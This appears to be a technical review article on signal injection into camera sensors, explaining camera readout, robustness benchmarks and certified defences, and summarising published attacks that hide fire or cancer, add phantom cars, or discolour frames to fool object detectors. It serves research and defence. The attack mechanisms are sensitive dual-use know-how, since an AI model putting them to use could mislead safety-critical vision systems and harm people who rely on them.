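# Signal injection into camera sensors, and whether digital robustness tests of vision models can catch it

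## How a camera feeds a vision model, and what a digital robustness test checks

Sensor-level signal injection means deliberately sending energy into a sensor, as radio waves, sound or light, so that its output no longer matches the scene. In a camera, this corrupts the image before any software receives it. Vision models are programs that label objects in images or use images to steer machines. Their evaluators mostly study a different kind of failure with digital robustness tests, which alter stored images in software and measure how often the model still answers correctly. Published experiments show that injection into cameras works. Whether a digital test is relevant to it depends on where each alteration enters the image's path from sensor to model.

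### From light to numbers

Suppose a camera on a car faces a stop sign. The lens focuses light from the scene onto a chip with a grid of millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode is a transducer, a part that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. During the exposure, it gathers charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. During readout, the sensor turns each charge into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) turns it into a number. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The numbers travel as a stream of raw pixel data, over a cable or the metal tracks of a circuit board, to a processing unit, which rebuilds the picture and passes it to a vision model. The model's output then informs a decision, such as whether to brake.

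Cameras differ in how and where they carry out the readout. *GhostShot* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence in a CCD (charge-coupled device). Control voltages push the charge from cell to cell, row after row, until it reaches an output circuit that converts it to a voltage. For every pixel, an analogue front end then samples the level just after a reset and the level that carries the picture, and keeps the difference, which removes much of the noise. The ADC then digitises the signal at 10 to 12 bits in consumer CCD cameras and up to 14 in professional ones, which gives between 1,024 and 16,384 levels of brightness. *A Review of Image Sensors Used in Near-Infrared and Shortwave Infrared Fluorescence Imaging* (Zhu and Jonathan, 2024) reports that CCDs generally use a single ADC for the whole array. The pixels therefore pass one after another through the same analogue circuit.

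A CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) sensor converts charge to voltage at the pixel, where each photodiode has its own amplifier. Digitisation also happens in parallel. *Circuit Techniques to Improve Low-Light Characteristics and High-Accuracy Evaluation System* (2022) reports thousands of analogue-to-digital converters per chip and considers one per column the best choice for high resolution and low power. CMOS sensors dominate consumer products, largely because they cost less than CCDs. CCDs are still used where image quality matters more than price, and Ren and colleagues list medical diagnostics, security surveillance, industrial inspection and astronomy among their uses.

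Most consumer CMOS sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the picture row by row, so different rows record slightly different moments. Zhang and colleagues describe a common scheme in which one row is still gathering light while the sensor reads out the row before it. A fast-moving car looks slanted because it has moved by the time the lower rows begin their exposure. A flickering lamp leaves light and dark bands across the frame. *Performance Analysis of Visible Light Communication Using CMOS Sensors* (2016) explains how the bands from a flashing LED can carry several bits of data in one frame.

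### From numbers to a picture

A photodiode measures how much light arrives but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of tiny colour filters. The usual layout is the Bayer pattern, which repeats a two-by-two block of one red filter, one blue and two green. On the stop sign, photodiodes under red filters collect plenty of charge while their neighbours collect little. Each pixel therefore records one colour, and a step called demosaicing estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. Two thirds of the colour values in the resulting image are estimates, and a wrong raw value can spread into the colours of neighbouring pixels.

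Demosaicing is one task of the image signal processor (ISP), the hardware or software that turns raw pixel numbers into a finished colour image. Cameras also subtract a black level, a baseline that they measure on pixels under an opaque cover. *FreqAdapt* (2026) sets out a conventional ISP sequence:

1. Linearisation corrects irregularities in the sensor's response, so that twice the light again means twice the number.
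2. Demosaicing rebuilds full colour at every pixel.
3. White balance multiplies the colour channels by separate gains, so that a grey object looks grey under the lighting of the moment.
4. A three-by-three matrix converts the camera's own colours to a standard colour space.
5. Gamma correction bends the brightness scale to suit human vision.
6. Sharpening amplifies fine detail, to make up for softness from the lens and from demosaicing.

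The order of the processing steps varies between manufacturers. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) points out that the pipeline is designed for human viewers and often discards or distorts physical cues in the raw data. Vision models still learn mostly from its output, which is normally in sRGB, the colour space of ordinary screens. *ILLRAW* (2026) notes that researchers develop most object detectors on sRGB images. This is partly because far more of these images are available. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has over a million images, while PASCAL RAW, a raw collection for object detection, has 4,259.

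### Who attacks, and what they may change

A security claim needs a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts goals into breaking a system's availability, integrity or privacy. For a vision model the main concern is integrity, where the attacker wants either any wrong output or a specific one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the model's design, training data and settings, to black-box, where they can at most submit inputs and see the results. The attacker's means are whatever they can alter, such as the training data or the images that reach a finished model.

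*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), still a standard reference, argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. It also argues that if a defence claims to withstand changes of one kind and size, an attack that succeeds with another kind is useful to know about but does not break the defence.

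The best-studied attack on images is the digital adversarial example, a finished digital image altered, usually by an optimisation procedure, so that a model produces a wrong output. NIST traces the gradient-based method to 2013, when groups around Szegedy and Biggio independently developed it. The fast gradient sign method followed. It computes how the model's error changes with each pixel value, then takes one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted limits. PGD remains central to current tests.

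In symbols, let x be the image, written as a long list of numbers, let y be its correct label, and let f be the model. The attacker seeks a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed, also called the radius. All the images x + d that respect the limit form the perturbation set. An evaluator who wants a single score for the model can take, for every test image, the worst error L that any permitted change produces, and average over the images. Carlini and colleagues write this as

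E [ max L(f(x + d), y) ], with the maximum over all d that satisfy ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness tests commonly use two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change, which the attacker may spread across the image or concentrate in one place. For example, a small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. An L2 limit of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, lets the attacker change all of them by a little over 2 steps each, or a single one by about half its full range. Each of these two limits allows some changes that the other excludes, and both exclude many ordinary faults, such as one pixel turning from black to white or the whole picture brightening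 by 10 steps.

Researchers now use the same definition for much more than image labelling. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four robot-control agents on 20 simulated tasks by adding changes with bounded L-infinity norm to the agents' visual observations. Early or frequent changes were especially harmful because these agents carry their estimate of the situation from one frame to the next.

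### Surviving a search, and having a proof

Evaluators usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly under a standard attack. The reference leaderboard, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack as its standard attack, a bundle of four methods with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four as two variants of PGD, a method that looks for the nearest point at which the label flips, and Square Attack, which searches at random using only the model's outputs.

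The radii have become conventions. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled figures for all 186 adversarially trained models in the leaderboard's four tracks. In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Images | Norm and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
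|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

These settings were still in use through 2026. *Auto-ART* (2026) used a March snapshot of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, and a November paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), tested ImageNet models at 4/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a drop of about 18 points from changes of at most 8 steps per colour value. Robust models also have lower clean accuracy than conventionally trained models of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the track.

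Measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searches for images that fool the model. In the November ImageNet tests, one model kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack, a stronger search that found failures PGD had missed on the same images and within the same radius. A defence can also make a model look more robust than it is, by design or by accident, if it scrambles the gradients that guide the attack without removing the failures. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each. A robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper bound that a later attack may lower.

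Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no change within the set alters the answer. The most widely used method for large models is randomised smoothing. The evaluator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the model returns most often. Let p be the probability of that label under noise, and σ the strength of the noise. If p exceeds one half, a theorem guarantees that the majority label stays the same for every change whose L2 norm is below

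R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the time gives a radius of about 0.64, and one that wins 99% of the time gives about 1.16. Because the evaluator can only estimate p from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty. As *RRISE* (2026) stresses, it covers any change within the radius, whatever the source. The method is expensive: the same paper cites up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

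Certified sets are also small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. One earlier method certifies correct answers for 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, and for 29.2% at a radius of 3.0, which is just enough to cover one pixel turning from black to white in all three colours.

### Noise, blur and fog

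In a corruption benchmark, the evaluator degrades images by fixed recipes, such as noise, blur or fog, and records how far the model's accuracy drops. The evaluator doesn't consult the model when degrading the images, since bad weather isn't tailored to a model's weak points either. The changes can be far larger than anything in an adversarial perturbation set, but the benchmark can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. A search for the worst case may find such a failure if it lies inside the perturbation set.

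Cui and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, RAW-Bench, with 17 corruptions. They range from poor lighting, weather and blur to dead pixel rows and the different colour response of another camera. The fog recipe shows how such a test works. For each pixel, the software estimates the distance s to the object in view and computes how much light would get through, t = e^(−βs), where β sets the density of the fog. It then mixes the original value x with the brightness A of the fog itself:

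new value = x · t + A · (1 − t).

Near objects keep most of their contrast, while distant ones fade into an even grey. The software simulates overexposure by multiplying the light by a factor between 3.5 and 5.

RAW-Bench applies its simulated corruptions to raw data, whereas most earlier robustness benchmarks started from finished sRGB images, according to Cui and colleagues. But raw files are also recordings, so when the benchmark imitates the rounding error of an ADC, it adds random numbers to values that a real ADC has already produced.

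### Where a digital test begins

In the example in RobustBench's instructions, the user loads 50 stored CIFAR-10 images and a model, then runs an attack on the pair, all without a camera. Carlini and colleagues state the assumption behind this practice, which researchers often leave unstated: the attacker can edit the pixels directly. The usual digital test therefore begins at the model's input, after the ISP. A test on raw files begins one stage earlier, between the data link and the ISP. Both tests take the output of the lens, photodiodes, amplifier, ADC and data link as given.

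## What counts as sensor-level signal injection

Sensor-level signal injection means intentionally sending energy into a sensor so that its output no longer matches the scene. This excludes accidental interference. It also excludes a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker emits no energy, and a car's headlights, because they brighten the road itself and the camera's output still matches the scene.

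Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere and use different names. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, found that researchers wrote of injection, intentional interference, spoofing and non-linearity, and that some gave the attacks no name. Their definition covers attacks that manipulate interfaces not intended for communication, creating a mismatch between a physical property and its digitised version without changing the property itself. This includes radio waves that put false sound into a microphone's recording, but not an open flame held to a temperature sensor, because the sensor really is hot and its reading is correct.

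### The camera as a chain of functions

Interference can enter a camera at each stage of the path from light to numbers. Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK* (2020), express this in a model that needs little new notation. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for surveys in computer security.) Engineers already describe a sensor as a series of functions, each of which takes the output of the one before it plus some noise. For a simple camera, let x₁ be the light from the scene, f₁ the photodiode, f₂ the amplifier and f₃ the ADC. The number that comes out is

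y = f₃( f₂( f₁(x₁, n₁), n₂ ), n₃ ),

where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the unwanted disturbances at each stage. Designers expect some noise and try to reduce it, but they don't usually expect anyone to choose it. An attacker adds a second unwanted term. Let aᵢ be the energy that the attacker sends towards stage i, and let hᵢ describe how that energy travels to the stage and becomes a disturbance there. The noise at stage i then changes from nᵢ to

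nᵢ + hᵢ(aᵢ),

and the rest of the formula stays the same. Later stages process the sum exactly as they would process a genuine signal, a property that Yan and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust". The attacker may want a particular false reading, which they call spoofing, or may only want to make the readings useless, which they call denial of service.

Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, give a formula for a single pixel that shows the added term at work:

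brightness = gain × (charge from light + charge from interference).

Suppose the gain is 2 and the light alone contributes 60 units of charge, so the pixel should read 120. If interference adds 30 units, it reads 180. In this attack the added charge is never negative, so the attacker can only brighten a pixel, and can't brighten one already at the ADC's maximum.

Yan and colleagues divide attacks by where the false term enters. Pre-transducer injection enters at or before the transducer, which in a camera is the photodiode, and the attacker can use the same kind of energy that the sensor measures, such as light. Post-transducer injection enters after the transducer, where outside energy produces a voltage in a wire or circuit that was not designed to respond to it. The disturbance is usually weak, so it has the most effect if it enters before the amplifier, which strengthens it along with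 the real signal. A single wave can also reach several components at once, which adds several false terms to the formula.

The 2020 survey's table of published attacks lists only blinding with light for vehicle cameras. The post-transducer attacks in the table target microphones, an infrared sensor, and the leads of pacemakers and defibrillators. Köhler and colleagues demonstrated post-transducer injection on a camera's image sensor in 2021.

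### The wrong amount or the wrong kind of energy

In *SoK*, a survey for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort weaknesses by how the incoming energy relates to what the sensor should measure. An out-of-range signal is the right kind of energy but is too strong or has a frequency outside the intended range, such as dazzling light for a camera or ultrasound for a microphone that should record speech. A cross-field signal is the wrong kind of energy, such as radio waves that alter a picture.

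A cross-field signal must become electrical before it can affect a reading, which may take several conversions. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a laser aimed at a microphone produces heat, the heat produces movement, and the microphone turns the movement into a voltage, as it would with sound. The survey lists heat as a possible means of attack, but one not used so far because it is hard to send over a distance and to vary quickly.

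Four physical effects explain much of what both surveys describe. One is saturation, which occurs because a photodiode can produce only a limited charge and an amplifier can't exceed its supply voltage. Beyond these limits, more input gives the same output, so a street with a pedestrian and a street without one can produce the same white patch. Saturation can also turn a rapid disturbance into a steady error. Equal swings up and down leave a voltage's average unchanged, but the average falls if the circuit cuts off only the upper half of the swing.

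Resonance affects sensors with moving parts. Small pushes timed to an object's natural frequency build up a large movement, as on a playground swing. Many motion sensors contain microscopic structures that shift when the device moves. Sound near a structure's natural frequency can make it vibrate strongly, so that the sensor registers movement when the device is still.

Any conductor also acts as an aerial. It picks up some radio energy, especially if its length suits the wavelength, and the resulting voltage adds to any signal it already carries. In a camera, this happens in cables and in the metal tracks on circuit boards. The effect depends on the conductor's size. Xiao and colleagues suppose that ordinary radio interference rarely succeeds against microscopic motion sensors because their internal conductors are too small to pick it up.

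Aliasing arises because an ADC samples its input only at intervals. Films show the same effect when a fast wheel seems to turn slowly. At one sample per second, a wave that completes 0.9 cycles per second can give the same samples as one that completes 0.1. More generally, at a sampling rate F, a signal at frequency f is indistinguishable from one at F − f. Fast interference can therefore appear in the data as a slow, plausible change. Designers put filters in front of the ADC to prevent this, but real filters only weaken unwanted frequencies near their limit.

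Attacks often combine such effects. For example, sound may make a motion sensor vibrate, and aliasing may then make the vibration look like a slow turn. Yan and colleagues described many attacks as chains of five steps or fewer. This dependence on several steps helps the defender, because the attack fails if any step fails.

### Three meanings of "out-of-band"

Researchers often call these signals "out-of-band", but they define the term differently. Yan and colleagues use it only to describe frequency. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen also apply it to energy that arrives by a route the sensor doesn't use for measuring, such as sound that disturbs a motion sensor. Xiao and colleagues, who discuss the inconsistency, apply it to any response outside the sensor's intended function, including its response to a signal that is merely too strong. The same attack can therefore be classed as in-band in one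 survey and out-of-band in another, and a third survey can leave it out.

| Survey | What makes a signal out-of-band | Visible light that blinds a camera | Lidar misled by light pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Its frequency | Included, as in-band | Included, as in-band |
| Giechaskiel and Rasmussen | Its frequency or its route | Excluded | Excluded |
| Xiao and colleagues | Its strength, frequency or kind of energy | Included, as out-of-band | Excluded, as in-band |

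For cameras, it is most useful to define an out-of-band signal broadly, as any signal that the sensor responds to but was not designed to measure. Sensor-level signal injection also includes attacks that use signals the sensor is designed to measure.

### Stickers, malware and accidents

A printed patch on a stop sign changes the scene, but the camera records the patch correctly, so any error comes from the model. Yan and colleagues exclude all attacks that alter what the sensor measures, including fake fingers on fingerprint readers and decoy flares that divert heat-seeking missiles. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples because these exploit no weakness in the sensor.

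A sticker on the camera lens is a less obvious case. In *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), such a sticker made a model classify a keyboard as a computer mouse from most viewpoints. The picture no longer matched the scene, but the sticker only altered light already entering the camera and sent in no energy of its own. This is physical tampering, which falls outside the definition.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) shone light on the object itself. To a person, the object just looked lit, but the camera's rolling shutter turned the light into stripes across the picture. On balance this counts as injection, with the light entering the camera by reflection, because the stripes were not on the object and came only from how the sensor reads out its rows. One could argue against this that the lighting really did change and that each row recorded its own moment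 correctly.

Some attacks combine injection with a patch placed in the scene. The patch in *TPatch* (2024) depends on a particular blur in the image, which the attacker injects by directing sound at the camera's motion sensor. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) classifies this attack as "imaging device manipulation", so a search only for "signal injection" could miss relevant work.

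Software tampering can produce the same false picture without any interference. Malware might replace a frame, or an attacker with network access might forge a message from the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude forged wireless messages, such as false tyre-pressure readings, because cryptography can protect those links. In the threat model of *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), the attacker may generate electromagnetic interference near the camera but may not install malware, connect wires to the camera or move objects in front of it.

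Accidental interference differs from injection only in intent. *GlitchHiker* began with public reports of purple stripes in pictures from webcams, phones and small hobbyist computers, where nobody suspected an attack. Jiang and colleagues then produced similar stripes deliberately. The cause makes no difference to a model interpreting the picture, but it matters for estimating risk. An attacker can time the interference for when a wrong answer does the most harm, while the risk from accidents depends on how often they happen.

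### Hard cases

Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, aimed a projector at a camera from the side. In any lens, a little light bounces between the glass surfaces and lands in the wrong place on the chip, forming a patch called a ghost. The researchers placed a picture of a stop sign in such a patch, and an object detector labelled it as a stop sign. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude attacks that use visible light on a camera, because cameras are designed to record it. This attack still meets all three conditions, because the researchers deliberately sent light into the camera and the resulting picture showed a sign where there was none. If they had projected the same sign onto a wall, the camera would have recorded it accurately, because the sign would have been visible on the wall.

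Spoofing a lidar with light counts as signal injection for an evaluator, because it produces data that don't match the surroundings. A lidar measures distance by emitting pulses of light and timing their reflections, and an attacker who sends it similar pulses can make it register an obstacle that doesn't exist. This works even when every component functions correctly. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen therefore exclude attacks that relay a lidar's pulses, which depend on reaching the sensor before the true reflection and not on imperfect hardware. That exclusion is sensible for an engineer who wants to know which circuits to improve.

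Sound can blur a picture without interfering with the image chip's electronics. Many cameras have a stabiliser, which detects shaking with a motion sensor and compensates for it. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes how an optical stabiliser does this by physically shifting the lens. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to falsify the motion sensor's output, so the stabiliser corrected for movement that had not happened and blurred the picture from a stationary camera. The photodiodes correctly measured the light that reached them, so this attack would not qualify if "sensor" meant only the image chip rather than the whole camera, including the parts that control where the light falls. The broader definition is better because the model receives the camera's picture and has no separate access to the chip.

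### Interference after digitisation

Some of the best-studied attacks on cameras take place after the ADC, on the link that carries the raw pixel values to the processor. These attacks are left out if injection is limited to the stage before digitisation, while the signal is still a voltage, and anything later is treated as a matter for software security. Yan and colleagues adopt this limit and exclude attacks on the digital transmission of sensor data.

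Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, write the path of an image as

output = C(R(I)),

where I is the raw image, R is the processing that rebuilds a colour picture, and C is the vision model. The attacker cannot alter R or C. Interference on the cable flips bits in some of the packets that carry the rows of I, the receiver drops those packets, and later rows move up to fill the gaps. R then applies the wrong colour filter pattern to the displaced rows, and coloured strips appear. The ADC has done its work correctly throughout.

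The visible damage can suggest where interference entered. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also directed interference at a camera's cable, but they saw translucent rainbow bands and no lost packets. They think it highly likely that the signal acted on the pixels before digitisation, though they leave the exact mechanism to later work. If they are right, a rule based on digitisation would classify two very similar experiments differently.

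Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *SoK*, a survey of electromagnetic attacks, by considering how a digital input physically works. It measures a voltage and decides whether it stands for 0 or 1, so it is in effect an ADC with only two possible outputs. They call any such circuit a sampler. Its output depends on the input voltage, a clock that sets when the voltage is measured, and a reference voltage to compare it against. Interference with any of the three can change the result. On this view, the camera's data become a voltage again each time they travel along a wire, and the receiver has to digitise them again.

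This suggests a wider class of attacks, in which someone deliberately sends energy into a camera system and corrupts the image before the model's input is formed. The class includes attacks on the lens, the stabiliser, the pixels, the ADC and the cable. It would also include interference that disturbs the ISP's calculations. It excludes interference that makes a processor miscalculate while running the model, because the input has already been formed by then. In the 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues separate signal injection from fault injection, which causes errors in a processor, typically to extract encryption keys or get past a security check. The wider class covers the part of the image's path that the usual digital test does not test.

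### Why a sensor cannot authenticate what it measures

Cryptography can show that a message is genuine. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code matches the message. Light from a stop sign carries no such code. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue that there is no way to authenticate a physical measurement or the analogue part of the connection that follows it.

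Under the pixel formula with a gain of 2, a reading of 180 may come from 90 units of charge from light and none from interference, or from 60 units from light and 30 from interference. The reading alone is not enough to tell which occurred. Köhler and colleagues likewise note that the image sensor cannot determine whether charge came from its photodiodes or from interference. If the camera then signs the picture cryptographically, the signature proves only that this camera produced these numbers. A lidar can vary its pulses and check that the reflections vary with them, but an ordinary camera emits nothing, so it cannot make this check.

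The cable after the ADC is an exception, because the correct pixel values are already digital at that point and the sender can attach an error check to them. In the *GlitchHiker* experiments, the receiving chip detected transmission errors, set an error flag, discarded the damaged rows and wrote the next good row in their place. The ISP then processed whatever was in memory.

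## Electromagnetic interference with CCD and CMOS cameras

Radio interference can put a recognisable picture into the output of a CCD camera, but in CMOS cameras it mostly produces noisy pixels, lost rows and coloured bands. This is because a CCD reads out its pixels through a shared analogue path, which gives interference more opportunity to enter before amplification than the separate pixel circuits of a CMOS sensor do. The best-documented weak point of a CMOS camera is its link to the processor.

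### How a disturbance in time becomes a pattern in space

Suppose a CCD has 1,000 pixels in each row and the camera reads them from left to right and top to bottom. If n pixels have already gone through, the next reading belongs in

row = ⌊n / 1,000⌋, column = n mod 1,000,

where the brackets mean rounding down, "mod" gives the remainder, and both counts start at zero. The camera places each reading only by its turn in the queue. A disturbance that lasts for 50 pixels therefore brightens a short horizontal dash. One that recurs every 1,000 pixels always falls in the same column and leaves a vertical line. If it recurs every 1,001 pixels, it moves one column to the right on each row, and the line slants. A disturbance that rises and falls over 20 rows leaves broad horizontal bands.

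Ren and colleagues saw vertical, slanted and horizontal stripes in their CCD experiments. Because of aliasing, a disturbance much faster than the readout can produce the same broad stripes as a slow one.

Köhler and colleagues give three reasons why CCDs are especially vulnerable to electromagnetic interference. First, the charge travels a long way through components that can pick up interference. Second, the amplifier is at the end of that path, so it also amplifies any interference picked up along the way. Third, the pixels are read out one at a time, so a brief disturbance can affect one pixel without affecting its neighbours. In a CMOS sensor that digitises a whole row at once, a brief disturbance should reach every column at the same moment. An attacker could then time it to target a particular row, but not a particular pixel within that row.

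### The first CCD experiments

In 2021 Köhler and colleagues tested two CCD cameras, an industrial model and a cheap board camera of a kind common in older surveillance systems. They put each camera in a shielded box and compared frames taken with and without interference, mainly by structural similarity, which scores identical images as 1. Under the most effective interference the score fell below 0.4 for both cameras. Ordinary noise accounted for some of that drop. The cameras automatically raised their sensitivity in the dark box, and even the best scores stayed below 0.8.

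The researchers also measured the changes with the L2 norm, which many digital tests use to limit an attacker's changes to an image. For the industrial camera, the interference that caused the largest change in L2 norm was not the interference that reduced structural similarity most.

They then put their research group's logo into a dark picture, and Google's image-recognition service read the logo's text correctly. But their attacker could not see the camera's output and so could not time the interference to the start of a frame. As a result, the injected pattern landed in an arbitrary place, sometimes split across two frames. The attacker also could not control its colours.

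The researchers tested the attack in practice on barcode reading, a common use of CCD cameras in warehouses. For each camera setting, they recorded 500 normal frames and 500 with random noise injected. Once the picture was bright enough, the software detected the barcodes in more than 99% of normal frames. In one of the settings most favourable to the attacker, the noise cut detection to 1%, although a person would barely notice it in the picture. Longer exposures weakened the effect because they increased the contrast between the bars and the background. The software was a conventional barcode reader, so the experiment doesn't measure how a trained vision model would respond.

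Köhler and colleagues repeated the test on two CMOS cameras (a webcam and a surveillance camera) and found no comparable effect. The webcam gave a few odd readings, which they attributed to its connection with the computer and could not turn into an attack. They concluded that the weakness came from the CCD design, but did not rule out other electromagnetic attacks on CMOS cameras.

### GhostShot and its case studies

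The 2021 method could add noticeable patterns only in the dark. In *GhostShot*, Ren and colleagues injected grey or coloured pictures under normal lighting. They tested 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original metal cases, and all 15 showed similar stripes.

The interference could darken a picture as well as brighten it. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, it raised a black background by up to 127 steps and lowered a bright one by up to 123. The pixel formula of Köhler and colleagues does not account for the darkening, because its added charge is never negative. The darkening is unsurprising in principle, because a CCD camera takes two samples for every pixel and keeps the difference, which a disturbance could push either way.

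The case studies on cancer and fire used equal numbers of positive and negative images. The researchers tried to hide the cancer or fire in the positive images and injected a false cancer or fire into the negative ones. The table gives accuracy (the share of all images the model classified correctly) and recall (the share of real cancers or fires it detected).

| Task and image collection | Images | Model | Accuracy: normal → attacked | Recall: normal → attacked |
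|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, Camelyon16 | 200 | DSMIL | 66% → 40% | 59% → 33% |
| Fire, NASA 2018 | 200 | YOLOv5 | 79% → 15% | 63% → 8% |
| Fire, NASA 2018 | 200 | FireNet | 77% → 18% | 58% → 9% |
| Fire, D-Fire | 200 | YOLOv5 | 83% → 21% | 68% → 11% |
| Fire, D-Fire | 200 | FireNet | 80% → 17% | 65% → 4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on such balanced sets. The fire models fell far below that because the researchers pushed each image towards the wrong answer. Random noise would not favour one answer so consistently. The cancer result is weaker evidence because the model was right only 66% of the time without interference, and the researchers describe cutting all 200 samples from one randomly chosen slide image. Tissue from other patients, or a better model, might give quite different figures.

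In the third case study, the researchers injected QR codes that held a short text, a picture and a script. They tried more than ten scanning systems, and all of them decoded the codes. QR codes are a demanding test of the injection because they need sharp edges and strong contrast over their whole area. The result is little evidence about vision models, because a scanner that reads a well-formed code is working correctly.

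The fourth case study put false cars and people into 60 night scenes. It then tested three object detectors, which are programs that draw a labelled box around each object they find, on those scenes. YOLOv4 detected the false car in 59 scenes, YOLOv7 in 58 and Mask R-CNN in all 60. All three detected the false person every time. Night scenes favour the attacker because a dark background leaves the most room for brightening.

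Ren and colleagues also tested two microscopes with manufacturer-supplied CCD cameras. They injected a cancer pattern into the live image of a kidney tissue sample, but reported no diagnostic error rates for this test.

To find out whether people would notice such changes, they showed 40 participants a mixture of real and falsified pictures in six categories. The participants judged 58% of the pictures correctly, slightly better than guessing. They missed 54% of the falsified pictures and wrongly suspected 30% of the real ones. They missed 85% of the falsified pictures of cells, but they had varied technical backgrounds, so this does not show that a pathologist would be fooled. The researchers had also matched each injected pattern to its background to give the attacker the best chance.

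All 15 cameras showed the basic effect, but the researchers used only one in the case studies, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cameras suggests. That camera had an analogue output, and they found cameras of that type more susceptible than digital ones. The attacker also had to know the camera model and could study a similar camera beforehand. The method could produce only strongly saturated colours, and it could not inject grey and coloured patterns at the same time. The researchers saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras.

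### What happens when a CMOS camera loses a row

In their 2026 paper on using covered pixels to detect interference, Zhang and colleagues list two main effects on CMOS cameras: wrong pixel values, which appear as noisy dots, and the loss of whole rows on the way to the processor. *GlitchHiker* explained in 2023 why such a small loss can discolour a large part of the picture.

In the Bayer pattern, rows of blue and green filters alternate with rows of green and red. When a row is missing, the next good row takes its place, so the ISP receives green and red where it expects blue and green. From there down the picture, it treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green.

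Suppose a patch of grass has red, green and blue values of 60, 120 and 40. If white balance changes nothing, the ISP now produces red and blue values of 120 and a green value of about 50, the average of the old red and blue, so the grass turns purple. A red brake light with values of 200, 40 and 40 becomes 40, 120 and 40, which is green. A grey road, whose three values are equal, does not change. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on a colour test chart, where green turned purple, red turned green, and the greys, black and white kept their colour.

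A second missing row realigns the image data with the colour filters, so the false colours form a band between the two missing rows. Losing consecutive rows swaps the colours only if the number of lost rows is odd.

The loss also shortens the frame, so the bottom of the memory still holds rows from the previous picture. A few losses are hard to see, but many leave a visible seam where the two pictures meet.

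### One band and six detectors

Jiang and colleagues produced such bands in eight cameras. Three were hobbyist or developer kits, and five were sealed products: two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, an access-control unit and a phone. Sealed products normally have to meet standards for electromagnetic compatibility, but Zhang and colleagues note in the 2026 detection paper that these standards address accidental interference and are not enough against a deliberate attack.

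To test object detectors, Jiang and colleagues displayed 100 driving photographs on a monitor, filmed them with three of the cameras and injected one band into each picture. They tested three YOLO models, which find and label objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed an object, reported one that wasn't there or mislabeled one. The average success rate was 82.7% against YOLOv3, 85.7% against YOLOv4, 93.4% against YOLOv5 and 98.5% against Faster R-CNN.

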